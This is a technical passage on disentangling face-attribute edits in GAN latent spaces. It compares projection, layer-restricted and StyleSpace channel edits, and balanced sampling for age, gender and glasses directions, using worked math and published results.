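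An average face can reveal a correlation that nobody thought to measure. None of the four classifiers tested for glasses, but glasses were plainly visible on the average old face. However, averaging doesn't measure how strong a correlation is, and a weak one may not be visible. It can also exaggerate a correlation. Classifiers labelled more than 77% of the random faces happy and only about 3% angry, so the average old face may look angry mainly because old faces smile less than the rest.

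An average face shows correlations among faces rather than the effect of an edit, so Pourramezan Fard and colleagues also edited their 10,000 test faces and counted how the proportions of the labels changed. Making faces old and making them young both increased the proportion of men. If the two edits were opposite steps along one straight direction and the scores were linear, one of them would have to reduce it. But GANalyzer uses a separate average code for each label, so its old and young edits need not be exact opposites. The count cannot detect glasses, and it misses any change too small to alter a label.

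### When the classifier is wrong

Re-scoring, attribute dependency and the label counts in GANalyzer all use a change in a classifier's output to measure a change in the attribute. But a classifier trained on photographs in which attributes are correlated can learn to use one attribute as evidence for another, so its output for an attribute can change even when that attribute has not.

Wu and colleagues found that their grey-hair classifier usually recognised grey hair on men but could miss it on women, and that their lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on men. If an edit makes a grey-haired man look like a woman but leaves the hair unchanged, the grey-hair score may still fall, and the measurement will then show a side effect that no viewer can see. Similarly, a classifier for the male label might respond to a wide jaw, so widening a woman's jaw would raise her male score even if everyone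 still saw a woman.

The same fault can hide a real side effect. If an edit makes a woman's face more male and also adds lipstick, the lipstick raises the lipstick score while the male features lower it, so the score may hardly change.

Wu and colleagues measured how far a classifier's logit moved and ignored whether it was above or below zero, because the movement better matched the visible change in the image. This helps when gender stays fixed, since stronger lipstick on a man still moves the logit in the right direction, but not when the edit changes gender. They also measured attribute dependency on unedited faces, changing only the random inputs that StyleGAN2 uses for fine details of hair, skin and background. The classifiers' outputs still shifted slightly, which gives a baseline for random error. This baseline would not reveal a consistent error, such as a classifier treating glasses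 as a sign of age.

In InterFaceGAN the problem also affects the directions themselves, because the same classifier chooses the faces used to fit a direction and scores the result. If it treats glasses as a sign of age, it will put too many people with glasses in the "old" group. The age direction will then tend to add glasses, which the classifier will count as successful ageing. Using a second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Doubinsky and colleagues trained a new one and found the same asymmetry between age and glasses, but they used the same CelebA labels and the same type of network as Shen and colleagues, so both classifiers may have learned to associate glasses with age.

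One way to look for such shortcuts is to edit images and see what changes a classifier's output. *Explaining in Style* (2021) does this with a StyleGAN2 trained together with the classifier, searching for the visible features that most affect the classifier's decisions. These features can reflect biases in its training set. For age and glasses, a simpler check would be to paste the same pair of glasses onto many photographs and score them again. Any rise in the age score would come from the classifier, because the people's ages would be unchanged. Testing whether people make the same mistake would require human raters.

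## Removing the overlap by projection

In PGGAN, an age edit also moves a face toward glasses because the age and glasses directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.38. Projection subtracts the overlapping part from the age direction before the edit. Shen and colleagues call this conditional manipulation. It uses only the directions they have already fitted, so it needs no retraining or new images.

### Holding one attribute fixed

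Let $n_1$ be the direction of the attribute to change and $n_2$ the direction of the attribute to hold fixed. The projected direction is

$$d = n_1 - (n_1^T n_2)\, n_2$$

The cosine $n_1^T n_2$ is the distance that a unit step along $n_1$ moves a code along $n_2$. Subtracting that many units of $n_2$ cancels the movement:

$$n_2^T d = n_1^T n_2 - (n_1^T n_2)(n_2^T n_2) = 0$$

The last step holds because $n_2$ has length one. In the linear model, the score for attribute 2 is $\lambda_2\, n_2^T z$, so an edit of size $\alpha$ along $d$ changes it by $\alpha \lambda_2\, n_2^T d$, which is zero for every face and every size of edit.

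The projected direction is shorter than the original, with length $\sqrt{1 - (n_1^T n_2)^2}$. For age with glasses held fixed, the length is $\sqrt{1 - 0.38^2}$, or 0.925. If an editor rescales the projected direction to length one, a unit step along it moves the code 0.925 units along the original age direction, so it ages the face slightly less than a unit step along the original. Matching a 3-unit step along the original direction takes a step of 3.24 units.

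If the linear model is right, projection gives the fastest ageing possible with the glasses score fixed. For any unit vector $u$ at right angles to $n_2$, the movement along the age direction is $n_1^T u = d^T u$, which is at most the length of $d$ and reaches that value when $u$ points along $d$.

### Holding two attributes fixed

An age edit that holds only glasses fixed still makes faces more male. After the subtraction, the overlap with gender is 0.49 − 0.38 × 0.52, or 0.29. To protect gender as well, an editor might subtract both parts using the original cosines:

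$$d = n_{\text{age}} - 0.49\, n_{\text{gender}} - 0.38\, n_{\text{glasses}}$$

This overcorrects, as the remaining overlaps show:

$$n_{\text{gender}}^T d = 0.49 - 0.49 - 0.38 \times 0.52 \approx -0.20$$

$$n_{\text{glasses}}^T d = 0.38 - 0.49 \times 0.52 - 0.38 \approx -0.25$$

Gender and glasses overlap with each other, so subtracting one also removes some of the other, and the part they share comes off twice. The correct coefficients $a$ and $b$ make $n_{\text{age}} - a\, n_{\text{gender}} - b\, n_{\text{glasses}}$ perpendicular to both held directions, which gives two equations:

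$$a + 0.52\, b = 0.49$$

$$0.52\, a + b = 0.38$$

The solution is $a \approx 0.40$ and $b \approx 0.17$, and the remaining vector has a length of about 0.86. Geometrically, Shen and colleagues subtract the projection of the age direction onto the plane that contains both held directions. For any number of held directions, placed side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$, the formula is

$$d = n - C(C^T C)^{-1} C^T n$$

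The coefficients are also the regression weights for predicting a code's position along the age direction from its positions along the gender and glasses directions. Those two positions together explain about 26% of the variance in the age position, and the edit uses only the other 74%.

The table below shows the linear model's results for five versions of the age edit, each scaled to move a code 3 units along the age direction. The last three columns give the movement along the other directions.

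| Age edit | Step needed | Glasses | Gender (toward male) | Smiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No projection | 3.00 | 1.14 | 1.47 | 0.12 |
| Glasses held | 3.24 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| Gender held | 3.44 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Both subtracted with the original cosines | 4.38 | −1.24 | −0.96 | 0.53 |
| Both held, equations solved together | 3.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Subtracting with the original cosines is worse for glasses than leaving the edit uncorrected, because it moves faces further away from glasses than the plain edit moves them toward glasses. But if one face in twenty starts with glasses, as assumed earlier, holding gender fixed also reduces the share of the other faces that gain them from about 27% to about 8%.

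Some published procedures remove several attributes one after another. *Transforming Facial Weight of Real Images by Editing Latent Space of StyleGAN* (Pinnimty, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes repeating the subtraction "one direction at a time". If the editor recomputes the cosine after each subtraction, the result is close to correct but not exact. For example, removing gender and then glasses from the age direction leaves an overlap with gender of about −0.07, because subtracting glasses puts some of the gender overlap back. Repeating both subtractions cuts this overlap to about a quarter of its previous size, so a few rounds are enough.

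*Continuous learning of face attribute synthesis* (2020) instead illustrates a procedure that keeps the first direction unchanged and makes each later one perpendicular to all those before it, so the result depends on the order. If gender comes first, a unit step along its direction still moves a code 0.52 units along the original glasses direction. This changes the glasses score, which still depends on the original direction even though the new glasses direction is perpendicular to gender. To protect an attribute, an edit has to be perpendicular to the attribute's original direction, not just to the other editing directions.

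### The edits shown for PGGAN

Shen and colleagues illustrate projection with pairs of edits to the same generated face. In one pair, the plain age edit turned the person male, while the edit with gender held fixed aged the person with little change in gender. In another, they added glasses while holding age fixed. They also showed that the plain glasses edit changed both age and gender, then added glasses with both held fixed.

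These few example images show that projection can work, but not how often it does. Later comparisons with balanced sampling measured the reduction in side effects.

One of the edits with two conditions visibly failed, merging the person's hair with the background. It seems to have been a gender edit, since Shen and colleagues give its conditions as glasses and age. They say this happened because hair affects gender and neither condition separates the hair from the background. They suggest training a predictor for the background and using its direction as a further condition.

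Another possible reason is that projection can produce combinations of attributes that PGGAN rarely generates. Suppose a face starts in the middle of the gender direction and moves 3 units toward old with gender held fixed. PGGAN's own faces at that age are on average 1.47 units further toward male, and only about one in twenty is as far toward female as the edited face. The training photographs probably include few such people, so the generator had fewer examples to learn from.

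### Attributes without a condition

Projection prevents side effects only on the attributes the editor chooses to hold fixed, and it can make others worse. In the table's smiling column, the plain age edit moves a face 0.12 units toward smiling, and holding gender fixed raises this to 0.35. In PGGAN, the male direction points slightly away from smiling, so subtracting it from the age direction moves the edit a little further toward smiling. The effect is small, but an editor who checked only age, gender and glasses would miss it. The cosine between smiling and gender is −0.10, only about twice the typical size for two random directions.

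*Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search* (2021) recommends choosing the conditions based on correlations in the training photographs. Older people in FFHQ tend to wear glasses, for example, so an age edit should hold glasses fixed. This works only for known correlations and for attributes that have a classifier. An age edit can still change a hairstyle or a kind of background that goes with age in the photographs but has no label.

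In a 512-dimensional latent space, an editor can hold many unrelated attributes fixed with little effect on the target direction. Each one removes on average 1/512 of the direction's squared length, so even 39 would remove only about 8%. But holding related attributes fixed can weaken the edit. For example, an age edit that held grey hair and bags under the eyes fixed would lose much of what makes a face look old.

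### Errors in the directions

The calculation above treats $n_2$ as the true direction along which the glasses score changes, but an editor has only an estimate of it. Let $q$ be the cosine between the estimate and the true direction, and suppose the error is unrelated to age. Projection then leaves a fraction $1 - q^2$ of the original overlap. With $q = 0.9$, an error of about 26 degrees, 19% of the overlap remains.

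An attribute may not have a single true direction. *Semi-supervised Image Attribute Editing using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) examined directions for smiling, hair colour, glasses and beards, and concluded that each attribute has a range of possible directions that lie close together. An edit perpendicular to one of these directions can still have a component along its neighbours.

Projection removes the extra overlap that arises when the age classifier rates faces as older because they have glasses. But if the fitted glasses direction contains some ageing, because most of the faces with glasses were old, then subtracting it from the age direction also removes some real ageing. Doubinsky and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that directions fitted to balanced samples were nearly perpendicular without any projection. So the size of the overlap depends partly on which faces are used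 for fitting.

A side effect can remain after projection, as Pinnimty and colleagues found when they edited photographs to make faces look thinner or heavier. They worked in an extended version of StyleGAN's W space in which each of the 18 layers receives its own code. One of them labelled 9,900 generated faces as thin or heavy, and they fitted a direction to these labels. Its cosine was 0.157 with the direction for an open mouth, −0.028 with age and −0.015 with gender. After they projected out the open-mouth direction, the mouths in their example images opened less, but in a small number of cases making a face heavier still opened the mouth.

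Two details of the procedure could explain this. The boundary for an open mouth classified only 75% of faces correctly, so the direction removed may have been a poor estimate. The edit also changed only the first eight layers. A vector that is perpendicular to another across all 18 layers need not be perpendicular across eight of them, so restricting the edit to those eight can bring back some of the overlap.

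Editing one attribute can still change another when the cosine between their directions is near zero. In W, making a face look older can add glasses even though the fitted age and glasses directions are almost perpendicular. Projection then changes the edit very little, because there is almost no overlap to subtract.

### Long edits

In a real generator, the direction that leaves the glasses score unchanged varies from place to place. For a small step from $z$, the score $s_2$ of the held attribute is approximately

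$$s_2(z + \alpha d) \approx s_2(z) + \alpha\, \nabla s_2(z)^T d + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, d^T H d$$

Here $\nabla s_2(z)$ is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest at $z$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes nearby. Projection removes the middle term if the fitted direction matches the local gradient. It does not remove the last term, which grows with the square of the step, so doubling the step quadruples this part of the side effect.

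Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail over long distances because it assumes linearity, and they suggest non-linear edits as a remedy. In PGGAN, which rescales each code to a fixed length, a very long edit produces the same image for every face, because almost nothing of the original code remains. They produced their most extreme examples by using the direction itself as the code. With projection, this problem appears at a slightly smaller amount of ageing, because a projected edit needs a longer step to age the face by the same amount.

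An editor can also recompute the gradient after every small step to account for the curvature. This doesn't remove the overlap, because at each point the direction that raises one score fastest may also raise another. *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* (2022) reports that changing gender this way can still change age. To counter this, its method excludes from the edit the 50 to 250 coordinates that matter most for the unwanted attribute.

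### Attributes that share a direction

If two attributes have the same direction, subtracting one from the other leaves nothing. If the directions differ, a higher cosine between them means that a larger step is needed to produce the same change. At a cosine of 0.9, the remaining length is 0.44, so matching a 3-unit edit would take a step of almost 7 units, well past the limit of about 5 units for keeping the same person. A 3-unit change stays within that limit only if the cosine is at most 0.8.

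Shen and colleagues acknowledge that projection can hardly separate attributes that share a subspace, but say that "it rarely happens in a high-dimensional space". For random directions, a result by Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) supports this claim. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, they proved that the angles between such directions concentrate around 90 degrees as the number of dimensions grows, and that the deviations, suitably scaled, approach a normal distribution. In 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 2.5 degrees.

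The attribute directions in PGGAN are not arranged like random ones. The angle between age and glasses is 68 degrees, almost nine standard deviations from a right angle. Two random directions would overlap this much less than once in a billion billion tries. A high-dimensional space has room for perpendicular directions, but whether the generator uses them depends on training, and training on photographs in which attributes are correlated encourages their directions to overlap.

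For the five attributes they studied, Shen and colleagues are still right that projection leaves enough of the direction to use, since the largest cosine, 0.52, leaves 85% of the length. But those attributes are quite distinct, and some CelebA labels are much more closely related. *Sampling Generative Networks* gives the example of smiling and an open mouth, which have a correlation of more than 3 to 1 in the photographs. If this means that the two labels agree on at least three faces in four, and each applies to about half of the faces, the linear model gives a cosine of at least 0.71. A 3-unit edit of one with the other held fixed would then take a step of at least 4.2 units, close to the limit.

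*EigenGAN* (2021), which trained a generator with separate latent dimensions for each layer, offers more direct evidence. One dimension controlled smiling and was also strongly related to CelebA's labels for high cheekbones, an open mouth and narrow eyes. The paper attributes this to the high correlations among the labels themselves. Some of the labels probably describe parts of one movement, since smiling lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes. An edit that added a broad smile while holding the cheeks and eyes fixed might get the intended result from every classifier and still look wrong.

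## Why projection fails in StyleGAN's W space and what finer controls do

Shen and colleagues fitted directions for their five attributes in StyleGAN's W space and found that nearly all of them were close to perpendicular, which leaves projection almost nothing to subtract. However, making a face look much older in W still added glasses, so a near-zero cosine between two directions there does not guarantee that editing one attribute will leave the other unchanged.

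### Cleaner edits, but still glasses

Most large edits change other attributes less in W than in Z. In Shen and colleagues' examples, ageing a face a lot in Z also changed its shape and hair length, and turning the head far to one side changed the skin colour. In W, the age edit left face shape and hair length unchanged, and the head turn changed skin colour less. Small edits gave similar results in both spaces.

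Across 2,000 re-scored faces, the age edit in W raised the age score by 0.54, the male score by about 0.03 and the glasses score by about 0.20. In PGGAN, the age edit had raised the male score by 0.35 and the glasses score by 0.08. The effect on gender therefore nearly disappeared in W, while the effect on glasses grew. Either the model's design or its training photographs could explain these changes.

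Comparing Z and W within StyleGAN is more useful because both spaces feed the same network that generates the image. In Z, Shen and colleagues projected the glasses direction out of the age direction and got an older face without glasses, so StyleGAN can make that face. In W, they considered that projection did not apply.

### Shen and colleagues' explanations

Shen and colleagues (2019) proposed that W sometimes stores correlated attributes together as one "style". They suggested that StyleGAN had learned "an eyeglasses-included age direction" that happens to be perpendicular to the glasses direction. This describes the result but doesn't explain it. A perpendicular edit can add glasses only if the glasses score depends on more than a code's position along the fitted glasses direction.

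A year later, they suggested that flat boundaries may be inaccurate in W because its codes have a more complicated distribution than a Gaussian, and that a non-linear classifier might solve the problem. A boundary can classify the generator's own faces correctly and still mispredict the effect of an edit, so this suggestion doesn't necessarily conflict with their other result, that flat boundaries classified faces more accurately in W than in Z.

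### Perpendicular directions with correlated scores

The equality between cosine and correlation in Z depends on the codes varying equally in all directions. For W, replace the identity matrix with the actual covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the codes. If the scores are still linear, the correlation between the scores for attributes 1 and 2 is

$$\rho_{12} = \frac{n_1^T \Sigma\, n_2}{\sqrt{(n_1^T \Sigma\, n_1)(n_2^T \Sigma\, n_2)}}$$

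The cosine $n_1^T n_2$ can be zero while this correlation is large, because the mapping network can stretch W in some directions and compress it in others. GANSpace relies on this unevenness to find its principal components. The unevenness could explain why Shen and colleagues found that the cosines in W no longer matched the attribute correlations in the training photographs.

However, it doesn't explain the added glasses. In the linear model, an edit of size $\alpha$ along $n_{\text{age}}$ changes the glasses score by $\alpha \lambda_{\text{glasses}}\, n_{\text{glasses}}^T n_{\text{age}}$. This change doesn't depend on the covariance, because an edit compares images from two specific codes, and it doesn't matter how common those codes are. For perpendicular directions, the change would be zero. So the fitted glasses direction must be a poor guide to how the glasses score changes when an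 editor moves a code.

### Predicting an attribute and producing it

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors. One records a brain signal plus heartbeat interference, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second recording from the first, so it gives both sensors equally large weights, although the second contains no brain signal.

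Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter, the weights that best extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma$ times the filter. The two point in the same direction in Z, where $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, but they can point in different directions in W.

The analogy with GANs is only partial, because a brain signal causes the recordings, whereas a latent code causes the attributes of a face. The pattern for age describes how the codes of older faces differ on average from those of younger ones, but not how a face changes when an editor adds that difference to its code.

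A small example shows how accurate, perpendicular directions can still produce a side effect. Suppose the latent space has only two coordinates, and the generator's codes fall at four points:

| Face | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Share of faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, no glasses | −1 | −2 | 45% |
| Old, no glasses | 1 | −2 | 30% |
| Young, glasses | −1 | 2 | 5% |
| Old, glasses | 1 | 2 | 20% |

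The generator makes an old face when the first coordinate is positive and adds glasses when the sum of the coordinates is positive. The correlation between age and glasses is 0.35, the same as in PGGAN's output.

A support vector machine fits the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes, which gives the direction (1, 0) for age and (0, 1) for glasses. Both boundaries classify every face correctly, and the two directions are perpendicular.

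A young face without glasses starts at (−1, −2). Moving it 2 units along the age direction gives (1, −2), an old face without glasses. Moving it 4 units instead gives (3, −2), where the sum of the coordinates is positive, so the older face has glasses. Projection cannot prevent this because the cosine between the fitted directions is already zero.

Glasses actually appear fastest along the direction (1, 1). Projecting that out of the age direction leaves (½, −½). An edit along this vector ages the face but keeps the sum of the coordinates at −3, so it never adds glasses.

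Using a pattern instead of a filter would make the edit worse. Here the pattern for age is proportional to (1, 0.6), because old faces in this sample have glasses more often. Moving the same young face by twice this vector gives (1, −0.8), which has glasses. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the conversion from filter to pattern to support vector machines, the type of classifier InterFaceGAN uses. The conversion is useful for interpreting brain data, but it would build the correlation between age and glasses into the age edit.

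The fitted glasses boundary is wrong only in regions that contain no codes, so testing it on unedited generated faces cannot reveal the error. A non-linear classifier might not help either, since many curves would separate the same four points perfectly. To find the error, the editor has to generate faces from the edited codes and score them. Methods that search for a separate edit for each face do this.

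In Z, the codes leave no such gaps. For Gaussian codes with variance one, a standard result called Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[z\, s(z)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla s(z)]$$

The left side contains the weights of the best linear predictor of the score $s$. The right side is the average gradient, which is how much the score changes on average with a small step in each coordinate. So in Z, the best linear predictor also describes the average effect of a small edit. This result applies only approximately to InterFaceGAN, because InterFaceGAN fits a support vector machine to extreme faces. But it may help explain why projection worked in StyleGAN's Z space and not in W.

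Nobody has shown that age and glasses in W behave like this example, but the explanation is plausible because W can have gaps for missing combinations of attributes. Curvature could have a similar effect without gaps if the direction that adds glasses varies across W.

### Editing only some layers

An editor can also change only some of the copies of $w$ that StyleGAN feeds to its 18 layers. Shen and colleagues divided the layers into five groups and tested each direction on one group at a time. Each column below covers a separate edit and shows how much the score for its target attribute rose.

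| Layers edited | Head direction | Smiling | Age | Gender | Glasses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0–1 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2–3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 4–5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6–7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8–17 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The glasses direction works almost entirely through layers 0 to 3, while the age direction still has a clear effect in layers 4 to 7. Restricting an age edit to layers 4 to 7 should therefore age the face with less risk of adding glasses. The table doesn't test this directly because it gives only the target scores. The fitted glasses direction has no effect in the later layers, but the age direction might still affect glasses there.

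Changing fewer layers also preserves more of the person's identity. On Shen and colleagues' measure of identity change, where larger numbers mean less similar faces, the full age edit scored 0.28. Editing only layers 4 and 5 changed identity half as much as editing only layers 2 and 3 (0.09 against 0.18) and raised the age score slightly more (0.23 against 0.20). A face edited only in layers 4 and 5 may still look less convincingly old if some signs of ageing, such as changes in face shape, depend on earlier layers.

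Restricting an edit to certain layers cannot separate attributes that depend on the same layers. Gender and glasses both respond most strongly in layers 2 and 3, so an editor who skips those layers to avoid changing glasses also loses most of the gender edit.

The separate effects of the groups also don't sum to the effect of the full edit. The five partial age edits raise the score by a total of 0.75, but editing all the layers at once raises it by only 0.54. The score's upper limit of 1 could explain some of this difference. Anyone who combines groups therefore has to measure the combined edit, because its effect can't be predicted from the separate figures.

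### One number for each channel

Wu and colleagues went a step further and edited individual channels within a layer. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly some learned visual pattern occurs in each part of the image. In StyleGAN2, layer $l$ first converts the latent code into a list of style parameters:

$$s_l = A_l w + b_l$$

The matrix $A_l$ and the constants $b_l$ are fixed after training. Each entry of $s_l$ controls how much one channel varies. StyleSpace, or S, is the space of the entries of $s_l$ from all layers.

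A StyleGAN2 that generates 1024×1024-pixel images has 9,088 style parameters. Of these, 6,048 control the channels that build up the image, and 3,040 control the steps that convert those channels into colours. Wu and colleagues found that changing the colour parameters changed only the colours in the image, so they looked for attribute controls among the other 6,048.

Adding $\alpha n$ to $w$ changes $s_l$ by $\alpha A_l n$, which generally affects every channel in every layer. An edit in S can change one channel without changing the others. Usually no edit in W can do this, because the 512 numbers in $w$ determine all 9,088 style parameters. S therefore allows much finer edits, but it also contains many combinations of parameters that never occurred in training.

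### How to find the channel for an attribute

To find the channel for grey hair, Wu and colleagues start with example faces that have it. They subtract each style parameter's average over all generated faces and divide by its standard deviation. For channel $u$, let $\mu_u^e$ be the mean of these normalised values over the examples, and $\sigma_u^e$ their standard deviation. The channel's relevance is

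$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u^e|}{\sigma_u^e}$$

A channel ranks highly if the examples consistently differ from the average face in the same way. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 examples per attribute, then changed each of the 30 highest-ranked channels and looked at the resulting faces.

The visual inspection is essential because it is the only step that tests what changing a channel does. The ranking alone would also pick up correlated attributes. If people with glasses tend to be older, a channel for wrinkles can rank highly for glasses. Wu and colleagues accepted the channels ranked first, third, fourth and sixth for glasses, and rejected the other two of the top six. The ranking resembles what Haufe and colleagues call a pattern, since it compares the average face with the attribute to the average of all faces.

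Finding a channel that controls an attribute can take far fewer examples than the 20,000 selected faces InterFaceGAN used for each direction. Wu and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 examples for smiling, sideburns and grey hair, and checked whether the five highest-ranked channels included one they had already confirmed. With 20 examples, the top five included a confirmed channel more than 92% of the time, provided they considered only channels that affect the relevant part of the face.

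They identified those local channels without attribute labels. For 1,000 generated images, they computed which pixels respond most to each channel and compared those pixels with a map that divides the image into regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. A channel counted as local if it matched the same region in most images and matched any other region at most half as often. In the model trained on FFHQ, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels met this test, and most of them affected clothes or hair. Four channels for the ear, for example, separately controlled its visibility, its shape and whether it had an earring.

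### Is StyleSpace really less entangled?

Wu and colleagues compared Z, W and S on three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate matters for at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one coordinate. Informativeness measures how accurately the codes predict the attributes.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
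| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The attributes are almost as easy to predict from W as from S, but each one depends on fewer coordinates in S. In a separate test, S also scored higher than the extended version of W, which has a separate code for each layer, though by a smaller margin (0.63 to 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.81 to 0.64 for completeness).

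These scores come from models trained to predict attributes from codes, so they don't directly measure what an edit does. They also depend on the orientation of a space's axes. Rotating the axes of W would leave the same edits available but could change W's disentanglement and completeness scores. S may score well partly because its axes correspond to the generator's channels, while those of W don't.

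Attribute dependency, which measures unwanted changes to other attributes for a fixed change in the target attribute, is a better test of edits. Wu and colleagues used it to compare single-channel edits in S with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace edits for gender, grey hair and lipstick. The single-channel edits had the lowest average side effects for all three attributes at every strength tested. They also changed the person's identity less.

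Of these edits, grey hair is the closest to ageing. InterFaceGAN added wrinkles along with the grey hair, and GANSpace made the rest of the face look older, but the single StyleSpace channel seemed to change only the hair. However, all three attributes in the comparison have a suitable single channel. The comparison didn't target age or glasses, so it doesn't show whether StyleSpace solves the problem that remained in W.

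### Attributes with and without their own channel

Wu and colleagues looked for single channels that control 26 of CelebA's 40 attributes. They left out the other 14, which were too rare in the generated faces, too subjective or too ill-defined. For 16 of the 26, they found at least one channel that controls the attribute cleanly. Smiling, lipstick, grey hair and gender each have one such channel, and glasses have four.

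In Wu and colleagues' examples, changing the gender channel clearly changed the perceived gender but left the hairstyle alone and altered the face very little. This is surprising because gender might seem to involve the whole face. The channel is in a 32×32 layer, whereas InterFaceGAN's gender direction worked mainly through the 8×8 layers of the original StyleGAN and had almost no effect at 32×32. The generators differ, but the two methods may also have found different changes that both affect the male label, with InterFaceGAN's including more of the face and hair.

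The search found no single suitable channel for the Young label, but it did find separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses. Wu and colleagues conclude that changing apparent age requires changing several channels together. An editor could therefore add wrinkles and grey hair without changing the four glasses channels. The editor would then choose explicitly what ageing includes, but those two changes alone may not make a convincing old face. For example, no channel controls only the bags under the eyes, because they are correlated with eye size.

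High cheekbones, large lips and chubbiness are also among the ten attributes for which the search found no clean channel. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to correlations with other visible properties in FFHQ, such as the correlation between high cheekbones and smiling. But channels for these attributes may still exist. The same search missed arched and bushy eyebrows, and Wu and colleagues later found a channel for each by looking for channels that affect only the eyebrows.

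### Editing real photographs

To edit a real photograph, an editor first needs a code from which the generator can reproduce it. Wu and colleagues searched for such codes in W, in its extended version and in S. The codes found in S reproduced photographs most accurately but gave the least natural faces when edited. Those found in W gave the poorest reproductions and the most natural edits.

This is probably because a search in S can reach a combination of style parameters unlike any that the mapping network produces. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a network to estimate the style parameters from a photograph, then refining the estimate with only a few search steps. This kept the codes closer to those of ordinary generated faces, and the edits no longer had obvious flaws.

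Later researchers looked for age controls in S that involve more than one channel. In *Multi-Directional Subspace Editing in Style-Space*, Naveh and Hel-Or (2022) assign separate subspaces to gender, age and race, so an editor can age the same face in several ways. The subspaces are perpendicular, but the age edit in W shows that this alone does not guarantee that changing age will leave other attributes unchanged.

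## Balancing the examples before a direction is fitted

Doubinsky and colleagues (2021) changed the sample of faces used to fit an attribute direction, whereas projection corrects the direction after it is fitted. Most of the PGGAN faces that their classifier labelled as wearing glasses were old men, and most of those without glasses were young women. A glasses direction fitted to these faces therefore also changes age and gender.

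In a revised version of the paper from 2022, Doubinsky and colleagues list three sets of images that can introduce such a bias: the photographs used to train the generator, those used to train the classifier, and the generated faces used to find directions. Correcting the first set would usually mean retraining the generator, so they balanced the generated faces.

Earlier researchers had balanced one or two attributes. *Sampling Generative Networks* removed gender from its smile vector by repeating examples until smiling was equally common among men and women. It used the same method to make separate vectors for smiling and an open mouth. Denton and colleagues balanced the Smiling and Male labels when fitting directions for other attributes.

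### Drawing equally from every combination

Doubinsky and colleagues balanced glasses, gender, smiling and age together:

1. Generate a million faces with PGGAN, or 500,000 with StyleGAN, and label each one for the four attributes. PGGAN needs more faces because some combinations are rarer in its output.
2. Discard any face for which the classifier's confidence is below 0.9.
3. Sort the remaining faces into 16 groups, one for each combination of the four yes-or-no labels.
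4. Choose a group at random, with equal chances for all 16, and take a random face from it without replacement. Repeat until the sample has 1,000 faces, or about 62 from each group.
5. For each attribute, subtract the average latent code of the faces without it from the average code of the faces with it.

The last step gives the direction

$$d_j = \frac{1}{N_j^+}\sum_i z_i^+ - \frac{1}{N_j^-}\sum_i z_i^-$$

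where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the codes of faces with and without attribute $j$, and $N_j^+$ and $N_j^-$ are the numbers of such faces. In the balanced sample, about half of the faces with glasses are old and half are male, and the same is true of the faces without glasses. Most of the difference in age and gender should therefore cancel when the averages are subtracted.

### Plain, projected and balanced directions

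Doubinsky and colleagues compared their directions with InterFaceGAN directions that they had refitted to the same number of examples. They also projected each InterFaceGAN direction to make it perpendicular to the other three. The table gives the average changes in classifier scores after each method adds glasses.

| Generator and space | Direction | Glasses | Male | Young |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
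| PGGAN, Z | Plain | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.29 |
| PGGAN, Z | Projected | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| PGGAN, Z | Balanced | 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Plain | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Projected | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Balanced | 0.35 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| StyleGAN, W | Plain | 0.51 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| StyleGAN, W | Balanced | 0.63 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

In PGGAN, the balanced direction has smaller side effects than the projected one and adds glasses more effectively. For each unit of change in the glasses score, the male score rises by 0.87 with the plain direction, 0.37 with the projected one and 0.22 with the balanced one. All three use the same generator, so the differences come from how the direction was chosen.

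The preprint gives the size of these edits as 0.2 units, and the revised paper as 2.0. Only the larger figure is plausible, because the plain gender edit raised the male score by 0.50 on average, and a step of 0.2 units would move only about 8% of faces across a boundary in the middle of the distribution.

Balancing worked less well for age. These are the results for making faces younger:

| Generator and space | Direction | Young | Male | Glasses |
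| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGGAN, Z | Plain | 0.15 | −0.31 | −0.04 |
| PGGAN, Z | Projected | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| PGGAN, Z | Balanced | 0.14 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Plain | 0.18 | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Projected | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Balanced | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
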